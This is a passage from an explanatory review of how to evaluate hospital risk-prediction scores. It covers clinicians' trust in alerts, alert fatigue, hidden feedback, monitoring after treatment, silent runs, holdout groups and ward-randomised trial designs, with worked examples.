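Suppose reviewers judge that a patient was recovering normally at 6:00 but not at 8:00, and the doctor ordered a scan at 11:00. An alert at 9:00 would have detected the problem two hours before the doctor acted. An alert at 5:00 would count as a prediction, since there was not yet a problem to detect. If the alert came at 7:00, the evaluator couldn't tell whether it detected the problem or predicted it.

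The result of the third test depends on what counts as recognition. A note of "suspected bile leak" can closely mark when suspicion began, but busy staff often write notes late or not at all. Orders have reliable times, but some are routine. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, 38% of lactate orders came from standard bundles of tests, which doctors may use without suspecting sepsis in particular. Treatment usually starts after suspicion, and diagnostic codes may appear days later. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several of these markers. They also recommend running the score silently, so that its alerts don't prompt the orders used to mark recognition.

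Their paper is a proposal and analyses no patient data. Expert reviewers would have to read many records hour by hour, which would cost far more than calculating an AUROC, although the paper suggests using validated rules for some conditions and having people check only a sample of records. Even then, the reviewers would see only the chart, whereas the nurse saw the patient. If she noticed at 5:00 that he looked grey and wrote nothing down, the reviewers would date the problem to 8:00, and an alert at 9:00 would seem to have come two hours before she noticed.

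## Does clinicians' trust settle at the right level?

An alert that fires before staff have noticed a problem helps only if they take it seriously, and that depends partly on their experience with earlier alerts. Staff can learn from that experience to use good scores and ignore poor ones only if they find out when a score was right, and in hospital work they often don't find out.

### Trust and reliance

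Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Trusting a system means expecting it to help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose if it fails. People tend to rely on systems they trust, but other factors also affect reliance. A nurse may believe an alert but have no time to act on it, or doubt it but act anyway because hospital policy requires it.

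Reliance is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Relying on a system beyond its abilities is misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Rejecting a capable system is disuse. Lee and See add that trust should be specific, meaning that people should trust each function of a system according to how well it works. On the invented ward, an alert is right 30% of the time and the absence of an alert is right 95% of the time, so a nurse who trusts both equally would be wrong about at least one of them.

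How much clinicians should rely on a risk score also depends on how harmful mistakes are. A clinician who would accept nine false alarms for each true one should respond to every alert on the ward, even while expecting most to be false.

Clinicians can trust an AI model too much and too little at the same time. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged the output of two versions of a model. They trusted wrong output at similar rates, 24% and 27%, but distrusted correct output at rates of 5% and 53%. The outputs were not risk scores, but the figures suggest that a change in design can greatly reduce distrust of correct output while barely affecting trust in wrong output.

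### How trust changes with experience

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every piece of advice. In each of 40 rounds, 75 adults, mostly in their twenties, tried to pick out a picture they had seen earlier, saw a computer's suggestion, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. The computer was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

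| First answer | Computer's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. The outcome had a much smaller effect than whether the advice was right. Participants whose first answer was right lost more trust if wrong advice led them to a wrong final answer (−5.0) than if they ignored it (−3.7), but a good outcome did not significantly increase the trust gained from right advice.

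The experiment can't show whether misses reduce trust more than false alarms do, because the computer always chose between two pictures. If clinicians on a ward lose more trust after worse outcomes, each miss, which may end in a death, should reduce trust more than a false alarm, which may waste ten minutes. But false alarms are far more common.

A simple model reproduces the main pattern:

new trust = old trust + 0.06 × (result − old trust)

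In this model, trust moves 6% of the way toward 100 after right advice and 6% of the way toward 0 after wrong advice. Someone whose trust is 75 therefore gains 1.5 points from right advice and loses 4.5 from wrong advice, much as in the experiment. The loss is larger only because 75 is further from 0 than from 100. Yang and colleagues see the larger losses as evidence that failures affect people more strongly than successes, but the model produces them while treating both alike. Participants' average trust at the end was 57, 74 and 82 for computers that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If their ratings can be read as percentages, they were only somewhat too low.

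In the model, trust settles around the percentage of advice that turns out to be right. A nurse whose trust in the ward's alerts starts at 75 would be at about 54 after ten alerts and 32 after fifty, close to the 30% of alerts that are right. Her trust in the absence of an alert would settle near 95. Both levels would be correct if she found out each time whether the score had been right, as the participants did.

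### What staff find out

When staff treat a flagged patient who then does well, they usually can't tell whether they prevented an event or responded to a false alarm. They may also never learn that the score missed a patient they didn't treat, because the patient may go home and become ill there. Even if the patient deteriorates on the ward, staff may not think to look up a score that never alerted them.

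| | Score is right | Score seems right to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, if nobody acts on them | 30% | 30% |
| Alerts, if treatment halves the risk | 30% | 15% |
| Alerts, if treatment always works | 30% | 0% |
| No alert, if staff learn of every miss | 95% | 95% |
| No alert, if staff learn of half the misses | 95% | 97.5% |

A score can therefore lose trust because it is useful. Suppose staff act on a share of alerts equal to their trust, so that trust of 40 means acting on 40% of them. If treatment halves the risk, trust settles at about 26, and 52 of the 200 flagged patients have the event. Acting on every alert would reduce that number to 30. If treatment always works, trust settles at about 23, and 46 patients have an event that staff could have prevented.

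Clinicians can keep trusting a poor score for the opposite reason. If a score flagged 200 patients at random, about 80 of the 800 unflagged patients would have the event. If staff connected only half of these events with the score, it would seem to be right about 95% of the unflagged patients. That is the same percentage staff would see for the ward's real score if they learned of every event it missed.

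How much staff can learn about a score's accuracy depends on what it predicts. A blood culture may confirm an alert for an infection the patient already has, even if treatment works, but no such test can confirm an alert that the patient will go into shock in six hours.

Asking staff for their opinions is unlikely to fill the gap. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model built into a hospital's record system. Staff could click a button to rate each answer, but they rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Resident doctors used the system often but seldom rated its answers.

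### When a doctor never learns which is better

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse the hidden-miss problem mathematically. A doctor repeatedly decides whether to act, for instance by doing a biopsy, after forming a judgement and seeing a machine's recommendation. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, who doesn't know which. A doctor sure that it was better would follow it, and one sure that it was worse would overrule it. The doctor updates this belief only after acting, because only the biopsy reveals the truth:

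new odds that it is better = old odds × (chance a better machine gives this advice ÷ chance a worse one does)

Suppose a better machine recommends a biopsy for 80% of patients who need one and 10% of those who don't, while a worse machine does so for 40% and 20%. Each correct recommendation then doubles the odds that the machine is better (80 ÷ 40), and each false alarm halves them (10 ÷ 20). For every 1,000 patients, a doctor who follows the machine sees:

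| Patients who need a biopsy | Machine | Correct alarms | False alarms | Doctor's belief that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Better | 80 | 90 | Falls |
| 10% | Worse | 40 | 180 | Falls |
| 20% | Better | 160 | 80 | Rises |
| 20% | Worse | 80 | 160 | Falls |
| 40% | Better | 320 | 60 | Rises |
| 40% | Worse | 160 | 120 | Rises |

The doctor reaches the right conclusion when 20% of patients need a biopsy. At 10%, the doctor loses confidence in the better machine because its false alarms outnumber its correct alarms. The machine also correctly clears 810 patients, but the doctor never verifies that. Eventually the doctor returns to personal judgement and biopsies some patients whom the machine would have cleared. Many of those biopsies find nothing, so the doctor regains confidence in the machine and follows it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends. At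 40%, the doctor may permanently trust or permanently distrust the worse machine, depending on whether its early results are lucky.

In this example, clinicians never come to trust the better machine lastingly if 11% or fewer of patients need action, and they can come to trust the worse one lastingly if more than 33% do. Serious events on hospital wards are usually uncommon, so the first failure, in which trust swings endlessly, is probably the more relevant. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* quotes de Véricourt's suggestion that people may not be learning how to use the machine, which is an alternative to explaining the failure by prejudice against machines.

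The model assumes that a doctor who acts on an alarm learns whether it was correct. That is true of a biopsy, but if a patient at risk of shock is given fluids and stays well, the doctor can't tell whether the fluids prevented shock or the alarm was false. Suppose 20% of patients need action, treatment prevents half of the correctly predicted events, and the doctor counts each prevented event as a false alarm. The better machine would then seem to give 80 correct alarms and 160 false ones, the same record as the worse machine in the table. Hospital alerts can therefore be subject to both kinds of hidden feedback at once. The result is theoretical, and no known study has tested it on clinicians using a risk score.

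### Alert fatigue

Clinicians override 49% to 96% of the alerts in their record systems, according to research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The paper's own study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug-safety alerts over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

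Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If the extra reminders caused this, sending more could reduce the total number accepted. For example, a clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders accepts an average of 0.6 per visit, while one who accepts 14% of four accepts 0.56. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, but it did not change with the number of patients a clinician saw.

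Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in clinicians' acceptance of them over time. But they cite another study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Neither study concerned a hospital risk score, and no equivalent measurement is known for one.

Hospital studies describe similar problems but measure them less precisely. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, staff said they distrusted sepsis warnings partly because false alarms were frequent.

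A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, though. On the invented ward, a nurse who judged every alert correctly would override the 140 false alarms among 200 alerts, or 70%. A nurse who dismissed 70% of alerts at random would miss, on average, 42 of the 60 patients heading for an event. Low fatigue isn't always reassuring either. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported none because staff did not rely on the alerts.

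Researchers rarely make these distinctions. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose defining fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. This definition would distinguish the two nurses, but nobody has yet validated it. For a risk score, someone would also have to judge which alerts deserved a response, and successful treatment can prevent the event that would have shown an alert was right.

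### The work of checking

Staff who don't automatically accept or dismiss alerts have to check them. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) describes how, when a system flags a patient as high-risk, the clinician reviews the underlying data, acknowledges the alert and records whether they agree, even if the patient's condition was already clear. If each check took five minutes, checking the ward's 200 alerts would take nearly 17 hours, almost 12 of them spent on false alarms.

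Greater accuracy may not remove this burden. Modi cites a study in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. Modi's article is a perspective piece with no new data.

Paperwork can also lead clinicians to follow advice they doubt. Modi notes that some clinicians feel they must explain themselves more when they ignore a recommendation than when they follow it. A hospital that tracks compliance would mistake the resulting agreement for confidence in the score.

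### When an update breaks good habits

Staff who have learned a score's strengths and weaknesses can make mistakes when the hospital replaces it. Suppose half of a ward's 100 events occur in surgical patients and half in medical patients. The old score predicts events well in surgical patients but poorly in medical patients. Nurses have learned this, so they rely on the score alone for surgical patients but watch medical patients closely, and notice 80% of the events the score misses among them. The hospital then installs a new score that flags more events overall, with no more false alarms.

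| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical events flagged (of 50) | 45 | 30 |
| Medical events flagged (of 50) | 15 | 40 |
| Medical events nurses notice without a flag | 28 | 8 |
| Events noticed in all | 88 | 78 |

Until the nurses change their habits, they miss ten more events with the better score than with the old one. Nurses who had never learned the old score's weaknesses would not have had these habits.

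Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a way to detect such changes before an update reaches staff. Like the AUROC, their measure considers pairs of one patient who has the event and one who does not:

compatibility = pairs both scores rank correctly ÷ pairs the old score ranked correctly

In their example of 11 patients, the updated model labels 10 correctly, up from 9, and the AUROC rises from 26/30 to 28/30. But the updated model mislabels one of the nine patients the old model labelled correctly, and reverses one of the 26 pairs the old model ranked correctly. It still ranks the other 25 pairs correctly, so its compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96.

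A higher AUROC leaves room for much bigger disruptions. When an update is at least as accurate as the old model, the lowest possible compatibility is

(old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) ÷ old AUROC

If a new score raised the ward's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80, it could still reverse up to 28% of the pairs that the old score had ranked correctly, which would be a compatibility of 0.72.

Developers can train an updated model both to predict accurately and to avoid such reversals. Using records of intensive care patients, Ötles and colleagues raised compatibility by an average of 0.019 compared with standard ways of choosing an update, a small gain, without a significant loss of AUROC. No clinicians took part, so the experiment can't show whether more compatible updates lead to better care. The measure also gives all pairs equal weight, although a reversal matters most if it removes a flag that staff relied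 on. Showing staff the higher of the old and new scores, as researchers proposed for SPARRA in Scotland, would keep every old flag if the threshold stayed the same, but it would cause more false alarms.

### Whether clinicians learn when to defer

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) think this picture underrates clinicians. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, they object that experiments usually force people to accept or reject a recommendation, whereas clinicians may follow part of it, or follow it only in urgent cases. Wrong advice can also prompt a useful test. For example, a false sepsis alert may save a patient's life if it brings a doctor to someone who is bleeding internally. Sivaraman and colleagues would measure how well a tool helps clinicians reach their own goals, not just how often clinicians agree with it.

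Their criticism applies to many of the automation-bias experiments, in which accepting a wrong answer counts as a failure whatever the clinician might have done next. But their position paper doesn't show how often false alarms lead to useful discoveries.

Some evidence suggests that people who trust automated systems can also monitor them closely. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53% of a system's failures, compared with 19% for those who scored low. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior clinicians checked the AI's output more actively than junior ones, yet rated their trust in it slightly higher (5.4 against 4.9 out of 7). The study had only nine senior and seven junior clinicians, so the difference in trust could easily be due to chance.

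Professional experience doesn't guarantee good judgement about when to defer to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and combined them badly with their own information.

No known study from 2025 or 2026 has followed the same clinicians for months or years to see whether they get better at telling a score's correct alerts from its false ones. The closest earlier evidence comes from the TREWS sepsis alert. Staff evaluated 89% of its alerts over two years, which shows that they kept paying attention but not that their judgements improved.

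Hospitals could give staff some of the missing feedback. Reviewers could examine a sample of dismissed alerts and of unflagged patients who later deteriorated, then tell the ward what they found. These reviews would reveal many misses. Staff would learn less about the patients they treated successfully, because even a careful reviewer often can't tell what would have happened without treatment.

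## Can a score's value be measured after clinicians have responded to it?

Measuring a score's value requires estimating what would have happened to the same patients without it. Once clinicians act on the score, the ward's records no longer show this. Some methods correct for this well enough to check whether the score still predicts accurately. Estimating its benefit to patients is harder and usually requires hiding the score from some clinicians.

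### Monitoring untreated patients

Staff leave some flagged patients untreated, so an evaluator could test the score on those patients alone. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) analyse this approach in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. The approach suits scores such as the sepsis alert TREWS, which estimate a patient's risk under ordinary care.

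The trouble is that untreated patients are mostly low-risk, and become more so as staff trust the score more. Suppose staff on the invented ward choose at random which flagged patients to treat, and the evaluator looks only at the rest:

| Flagged patients treated | Flagged patients left to monitor | Their event rate | Unflagged patients' event rate | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
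| None | 200 | 30% | 5% | 60% | 0.72 |
| Half | 100 | 30% | 5% | 43% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 20 | 30% | 5% | 13% | 0.56 |

The score is equally good in every row. Sensitivity and AUROC fall because they depend on the mix of patients, while the event rate at each level of the score does not change. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring "conditional" performance, meaning how often patients with a given score have the event. This is measured by the PPV and its equivalent for unflagged patients if the score is a flag, or by calibration if it is a percentage.

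Another option is to keep the AUROC but weight untreated patients so that they also represent those who were treated. If staff leave one flagged patient in ten untreated, each of those untreated patients counts ten times. This requires knowing how likely staff were to treat each patient, which changes with their trust in the score. A few heavily weighted patients can also dominate the result. In one simulation with high trust, a weighted method never detected that the model had deteriorated, even though it used the true treatment probabilities.

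Monitoring conditional performance works under either of two assumptions. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that among patients with the same score, those whom staff treat would have had the same event rate without treatment as those whom staff don't treat. The analysis can also match patients on other recorded features. The assumption holds if staff choose whom to treat at random, but it may not if they use clinical judgement. Suppose half of the flagged patients look ill and have a 45% risk, while the other half look well and have a 15% risk. If staff treat everyone who looks ill, the untreated patients have an event rate of 15%, so a score that correctly predicts the group's average risk of 30% appears to predict twice the true risk.

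The second assumption, constant selection bias, allows for such judgement as long as its effect doesn't change. In the example, untreated patients' risk is 15 points below the average for flagged patients. If every flagged patient's risk rises by 10 points, the untreated patients' event rate rises from 15% to 25%. The hospital still underestimates the average risk by 15 points, but it measures the 10-point rise correctly. The assumption can also hold when the number of patients treated varies. If staff always treat patients who look ill, and treat more or fewer of the others depending on how much they trust the score, the untreated patients still all come from the group that looks well.

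Other changes in trust violate the assumption. Suppose staff stop considering how patients look and treat a random 80% of those the score flags. The untreated patients' event rate rises from 15% to 30%, and the hospital mistakes the change in staff behavior for a change in the score.

### A chart for detecting change

To decide when a change is large enough to investigate, Feng and colleagues use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from industrial quality control. A simple version works like this:

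1. **Set a baseline.** Take the first untreated patients, assume nothing changes while they arrive, and estimate the event rate at each level of the score.
2. **Compare each new untreated patient with the baseline.** Record 1 if the patient has the event and 0 if not, then subtract the expected rate. A flagged patient with an expected rate of 30% contributes 0.7 or −0.3.
3. **Add up the differences.** Do this from every possible starting point up to the present, and keep the largest total, ignoring its sign:

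   C(t) = largest |sum of (outcome − expected rate)| over all starting points

4. **Set a limit.** Simulate many sets of outcomes for the same patients as though nothing had changed. Choose the limit so that only a small share of the simulated charts, such as 10% over the whole monitoring period, ever cross it.
5. **Investigate if the real chart crosses the limit.**

If 12 of 20 untreated flagged patients have the event instead of the expected 6, they add 6 to the total (12 × 0.7 − 8 × 0.3). Trying every starting point keeps months of ordinary results from obscuring a recent change. Because the simulations use the patients who arrived, the limit adjusts when staff start treating a different mix of patients. The full method also gives extra weight to patients with higher scores and keeps re-estimating the baseline.

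Feng and colleagues tested the chart on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an anaesthetic, using the records of 2,434 surgical patients. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, when the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and the department had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs. When the researchers retrained the model continually, the chart raised no alarm and the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. A model can evidently pass this test with predictions barely better than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5.

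An earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022), simulated three levels of trust. With no trust, treatment did not depend on the prediction. With calibrated trust, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk. With over-trust, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the patients' true risks changed at both ends of the scale, the level of trust had little effect on how soon the chart raised an alarm. When the change mainly affected high-risk patients, over-trust delayed the alarm substantially, because few such patients remained untreated. On the ward, it would take 1,000 admissions to collect 100 untreated flagged patients if staff treated half of those flagged, and 5,000 if they treated 90%.

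The researchers also deliberately violated the constant-bias assumption by having clinicians rely more on their own unrecorded information from the moment the model deteriorated. This reduced the chance of detecting the deterioration by 30%. They consider that timing unlikely, but clinicians who notice a score failing might well respond this way.

Hospitals could try to solve the selection problem by randomising the treatment. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, using a readmission model that prompts doctors to schedule a follow-up appointment. Randomising appointments sped up detection of changes in risk among patients who got one, but slowed it among patients who didn't, because it left fewer of those patients to monitor.

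These methods measure whether the score still predicts accurately, not whether patients benefit. They also assume that the score doesn't affect patients who go untreated. If nurses check 800 unflagged patients less often and their event rate rises from 5% to 7%, the group has 56 events instead of the expected 40. The chart may well raise an alarm, but the hospital would probably blame the score and retrain it.

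### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A model could instead estimate each patient's risk with a particular treatment and without it. *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, by van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), calls this "prediction under interventions" and explains why ordinary models don't provide such estimates, even if they include treatment as a predictor.

PREDICT is a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. It estimates a five-year risk of 15% for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs. Changing the entry for the drugs to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%, but stopping the drugs would not protect her. People who take them have often had high blood pressure for years, and the model doesn't include that history. A model built only from people who don't take the drugs would also estimate her risk at about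 11%, because those people tend to be healthier.

The mistake is common where the stakes are high. A review of models for patients on ECMO, the machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, found that all 58 studies included only patients who had received ECMO. In eleven of the studies, the stated main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO.

To predict risk under a treatment properly, developers must define the treatment and when clinicians decide whether to give it, and record everything that influences both that decision and the outcome. Developers who use data from randomised trials don't need to record these influences, but trials are often small and exclude many of the patients a hospital sees.

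If a hospital had trustworthy estimates of untreated risk, it could measure the score's benefit by subtracting observed events from expected ones. On the ward, it would expect 60 events among flagged patients and 40 among unflagged ones. If it observed 30 and 56, the score would have averted 30 events in the first group and added 16 in the second. The method could therefore, in principle, reveal harm to unflagged patients who received less attention because of the score. But the hospital would be relying on old estimates of untreated risk that it could no longer check, and any unrelated change in patients or care would look like an effect of the score. The method also requires treatments to be recorded, and records include antibiotic orders but usually not a nurse's decision to check on a patient.

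### Silent running before launch

Hospitals can avoid the problem for a while by running the score silently, without showing it to clinicians, to estimate its accuracy under current practice. Silent running can also reveal faults that earlier testing missed. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent use. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format differed from the development data. After the developers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

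Running a system silently, with its output hidden from staff, can't show how they will respond to it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes hiding a system's output from radiologists and counts the absence of automation bias as a safety advantage. That is reasonable, but the evaluation therefore couldn't estimate how much automation bias radiologists would show once they saw the output.

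The practice of silent trials varies a good deal, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, reports that researchers use inconsistent terms for them and have no formal guidance on running them. Besides measuring accuracy, the most useful thing a hospital could do during the silent period is record how often nurses check low-risk patients and how those patients fare. Both will be much harder to establish after launch.

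### Holdout groups

Developers can continue the silent run for some patients after launch by keeping a holdout group, as Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. Clinicians don't see the score for this randomly chosen group, but they can still give these patients any treatment. Developers then retrain the score using only data from this group.

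The size of the group involves a trade-off:

total cost = n × cost per patient without a score + (N − n) × cost per patient with a score trained on n patients

Here N is the total number of patients and n is the number held out. Holding out more patients leaves more people without the score but improves the score for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that an optimal held-out size exists if a well-trained score improves care and each extra held-out patient adds less benefit than the last.

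Chislett and colleagues point out that a random holdout group can also measure the score's benefit. Suppose the ward's alerts reduce the event rate from 10% to 7%. By the standard formula, a hospital that held out one patient in ten would need about 8,500 admissions, including 850 held-out patients, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The held-out patients would have about 25 events that the alerts would have averted. An even split would take only 2,700 admissions, but the 1,350 patients without the score would have about 40 avertable events.

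Chislett and colleagues think the acceptability of a holdout depends on the score. They think one might be justified for SPARRA, which gives Scottish general practitioners their patients' yearly risk of emergency admission, because withholding that score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. They call a holdout for the Epic Sepsis Model "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics". Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem, since hospital patients may be too ill to give it freely and volunteers aren't typical of patients in general. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues respond to the general objection to holdouts by arguing that a holdout confines the harm to one group, whereas retraining without one makes the score worse for everybody.

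The ethical objection is strongest if the score is known to help. Doctors usually justify randomisation by equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which option is better. Chislett and colleagues accept that equipoise may exist from when a hospital first deploys a score until someone shows that it works. Nobody has shown this for most hospital scores, so the uncertainty remains. The original Epic model's flags were no better than chance before staff began treatment, so a holdout group would probably have lost little by going without them.

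### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Gower-Winter and Krempl's proposal, which assigns predictions at random and compares outcomes, asks a narrower question: does a prediction affect the outcome at all? Their formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

where a and b are the two groups' event rates. The earlier figure of 60 patients per group, for a flag that halves a 30% risk, is a bare minimum, because the formula sets the expected result exactly at the threshold for statistical significance. A test of that size would miss the effect about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly twice as many patients.

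The number of cases needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. They also applied the test to real data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. In the men's section, position affected clicks, but the test detected this only about half the time, even with samples of 100,000.

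The test can also miss an effect that helps some patients and harms others equally. It compares patients who have a flag with patients who don't, but a hospital needs to know how patients across the whole ward fare with and without the score. Randomising whether staff see the real score would measure that without giving any doctor invented numbers.

### Randomising patients

The most direct trial randomly assigns patients on the same wards to have their scores shown to staff or hidden. This makes the groups alike on average, in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics, so the evaluator doesn't need to know why clinicians treated any patient.

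But the same staff care for both groups. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that people may work out how a score behaves and apply this to patients without a score. A nurse who has seen many alerts for fast breathing may start to act on fast breathing in everyone. That helps the comparison group and makes the score look less useful than it is.

Reliance on alerts can bias the result the other way. Suppose staff are reassured when they see no alert, and this raises the risk of every patient without one by two percentage points. If staff can't tell a hidden score from a low one, their false reassurance also harms the comparison group, including its high-risk patients.

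| Events per 1,000 patients | Score visible | Score hidden | Apparent benefit | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff treat each group independently | 70 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Staff also recognise and treat a third of high-risk patients whose score is hidden | 70 | 90 | 20 | 30 |
| Staff relax about everyone without an alert | 86 | 120 | 34 | 14 |

The true benefit is how many fewer events occur than the 100 in a ward with no score. In the last row, complacency more than halves the true benefit but makes the trial's result look better. Marking the patients whose score is hidden would reduce the false reassurance, although staff might then give them extra attention.

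### Randomising wards

Trials can keep habits from spreading by assigning whole wards to one group or the other, as the CONCERN trial did. The cost is statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Patients on one ward share nurses, routines and types of illness, so each additional patient from that ward adds less information than a patient from a new one. The standard correction multiplies the number of patients needed by

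1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards.

Even a small ρ greatly increases the number of patients needed when a trial randomises wards. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 1,350 in each group to detect a fall in the event rate from 10% to 7%. Randomising wards of 1,000 patients, with a ρ of 0.01, would require 11 times as many patients, or about 15 wards in each group. Extending the trial would barely help, because at that ρ a ward can never provide more information than 100 independent patients. If the alerts prevented only 10 events per 1,000 patients, the trial would need nearly 150 wards in each group, compared with the 37 in CONCERN.

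In a stepped-wedge trial, all wards start without the score and switch to it in random order. This suits hospitals that want every ward to have the score eventually, and it lets researchers compare each ward with its own past. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial of this kind that tested a model for predicting emergency admissions. But because more wards have the score later in the trial, researchers must separate its effect from other changes over time, as those running the Saudi sepsis trial had to do during a pandemic.

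Stepped-wedge trials also mix wards that have had the score for a month with wards that have had it for a year. If staff respond differently as they get used to it, the average effect may not match the effect in either group of wards.

### The trust of the period

Each of these trials measures the combined effect of the score and the staff's response to it, and possibly the effects of training, posters and the attention that comes with being in a study. A hospital would be adopting that combination, but it can change while the score stays the same.

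Suppose the ward's alerts avert 30 events per 1,000 patients in the first six months, then 14 after nurses begin to check unflagged patients less. A one-year trial would find a benefit of 22 per 1,000, but the average over three years would be about 17, and the benefit in the third year would be 14. A trial could instead understate the long-term benefit if staff distrust the score at first and learn to use it well. If the trial is large enough, reporting results by how long each ward has had the score, rather than as a single average, would show whether the benefit is shrinking or growing.

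### Looking separately at unflagged patients

Even a trial with the right overall result can hide harm to unflagged patients. If relaxed checks raise their risk from 5% to 7%, the ward's results look like this:

| | Score hidden | Score visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 high-risk patients | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| 800 low-risk patients | 40 | 56 | +16 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 86 | −14 |

The total alone would show that the alert succeeded. Someone who saw both rows might keep the alert but also set a minimum number of checks for low-risk patients, which could prevent the other 16 events.

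The system should store scores for both groups, so that researchers can compare patients who were flagged with those who would have been. The two groups' scores are no longer comparable after the first alert, because treatment changes a patient's later readings and extra checks give the system more data. Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting patients by their score at admission, although some who start out low-risk will later trigger an alert.

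A trial meant to detect complacency could follow these steps:

1. Run the score silently on every ward for several months, recording how often nurses check patients at each level of risk, and what happens to those patients.
2. Randomise wards to see the score or not, and keep calculating it on all of them.
3. Make deaths and unplanned intensive care transfers among patients with a low score at admission a main result, with a limit set in advance on how much worse they may get. Deaths matter most, because the score could change how readily staff transfer patients.
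4. Measure attention directly, through the time between checks, the number of unscheduled checks and how long unflagged patients who deteriorate wait for treatment.
5. Have reviewers who don't know which wards had the score read a random sample of unflagged patients' records for missed problems.
6. After a year or more, openly switch the score off on some wards for a short time. If checks and outcomes quickly return to their earlier levels, staff had been relying on the score. If they stay worse, staff may have lost skill.

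The fifth step draws on *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a paper on AI systems that grade other AI systems' work. In it, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend blinded random review because a system can't refer a case for review if it doesn't detect a problem. This reason applies equally to risk scores.

Such a trial would have to be large. With 800 low-risk patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, detecting a rise in their event rate from 5% to 7% would take about 25 wards in each group. Detecting a rise to 6.25%, enough to cancel a benefit of 10 events per 1,000, would take about 60 wards in each group. Detecting a change in deaths alone would take more, because deaths are rarer. The measures of attention in the fourth step could show a change with far fewer wards, since every patient contributes many checks, but they wouldn't show whether anyone came to harm.

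### Whether easier measures will do

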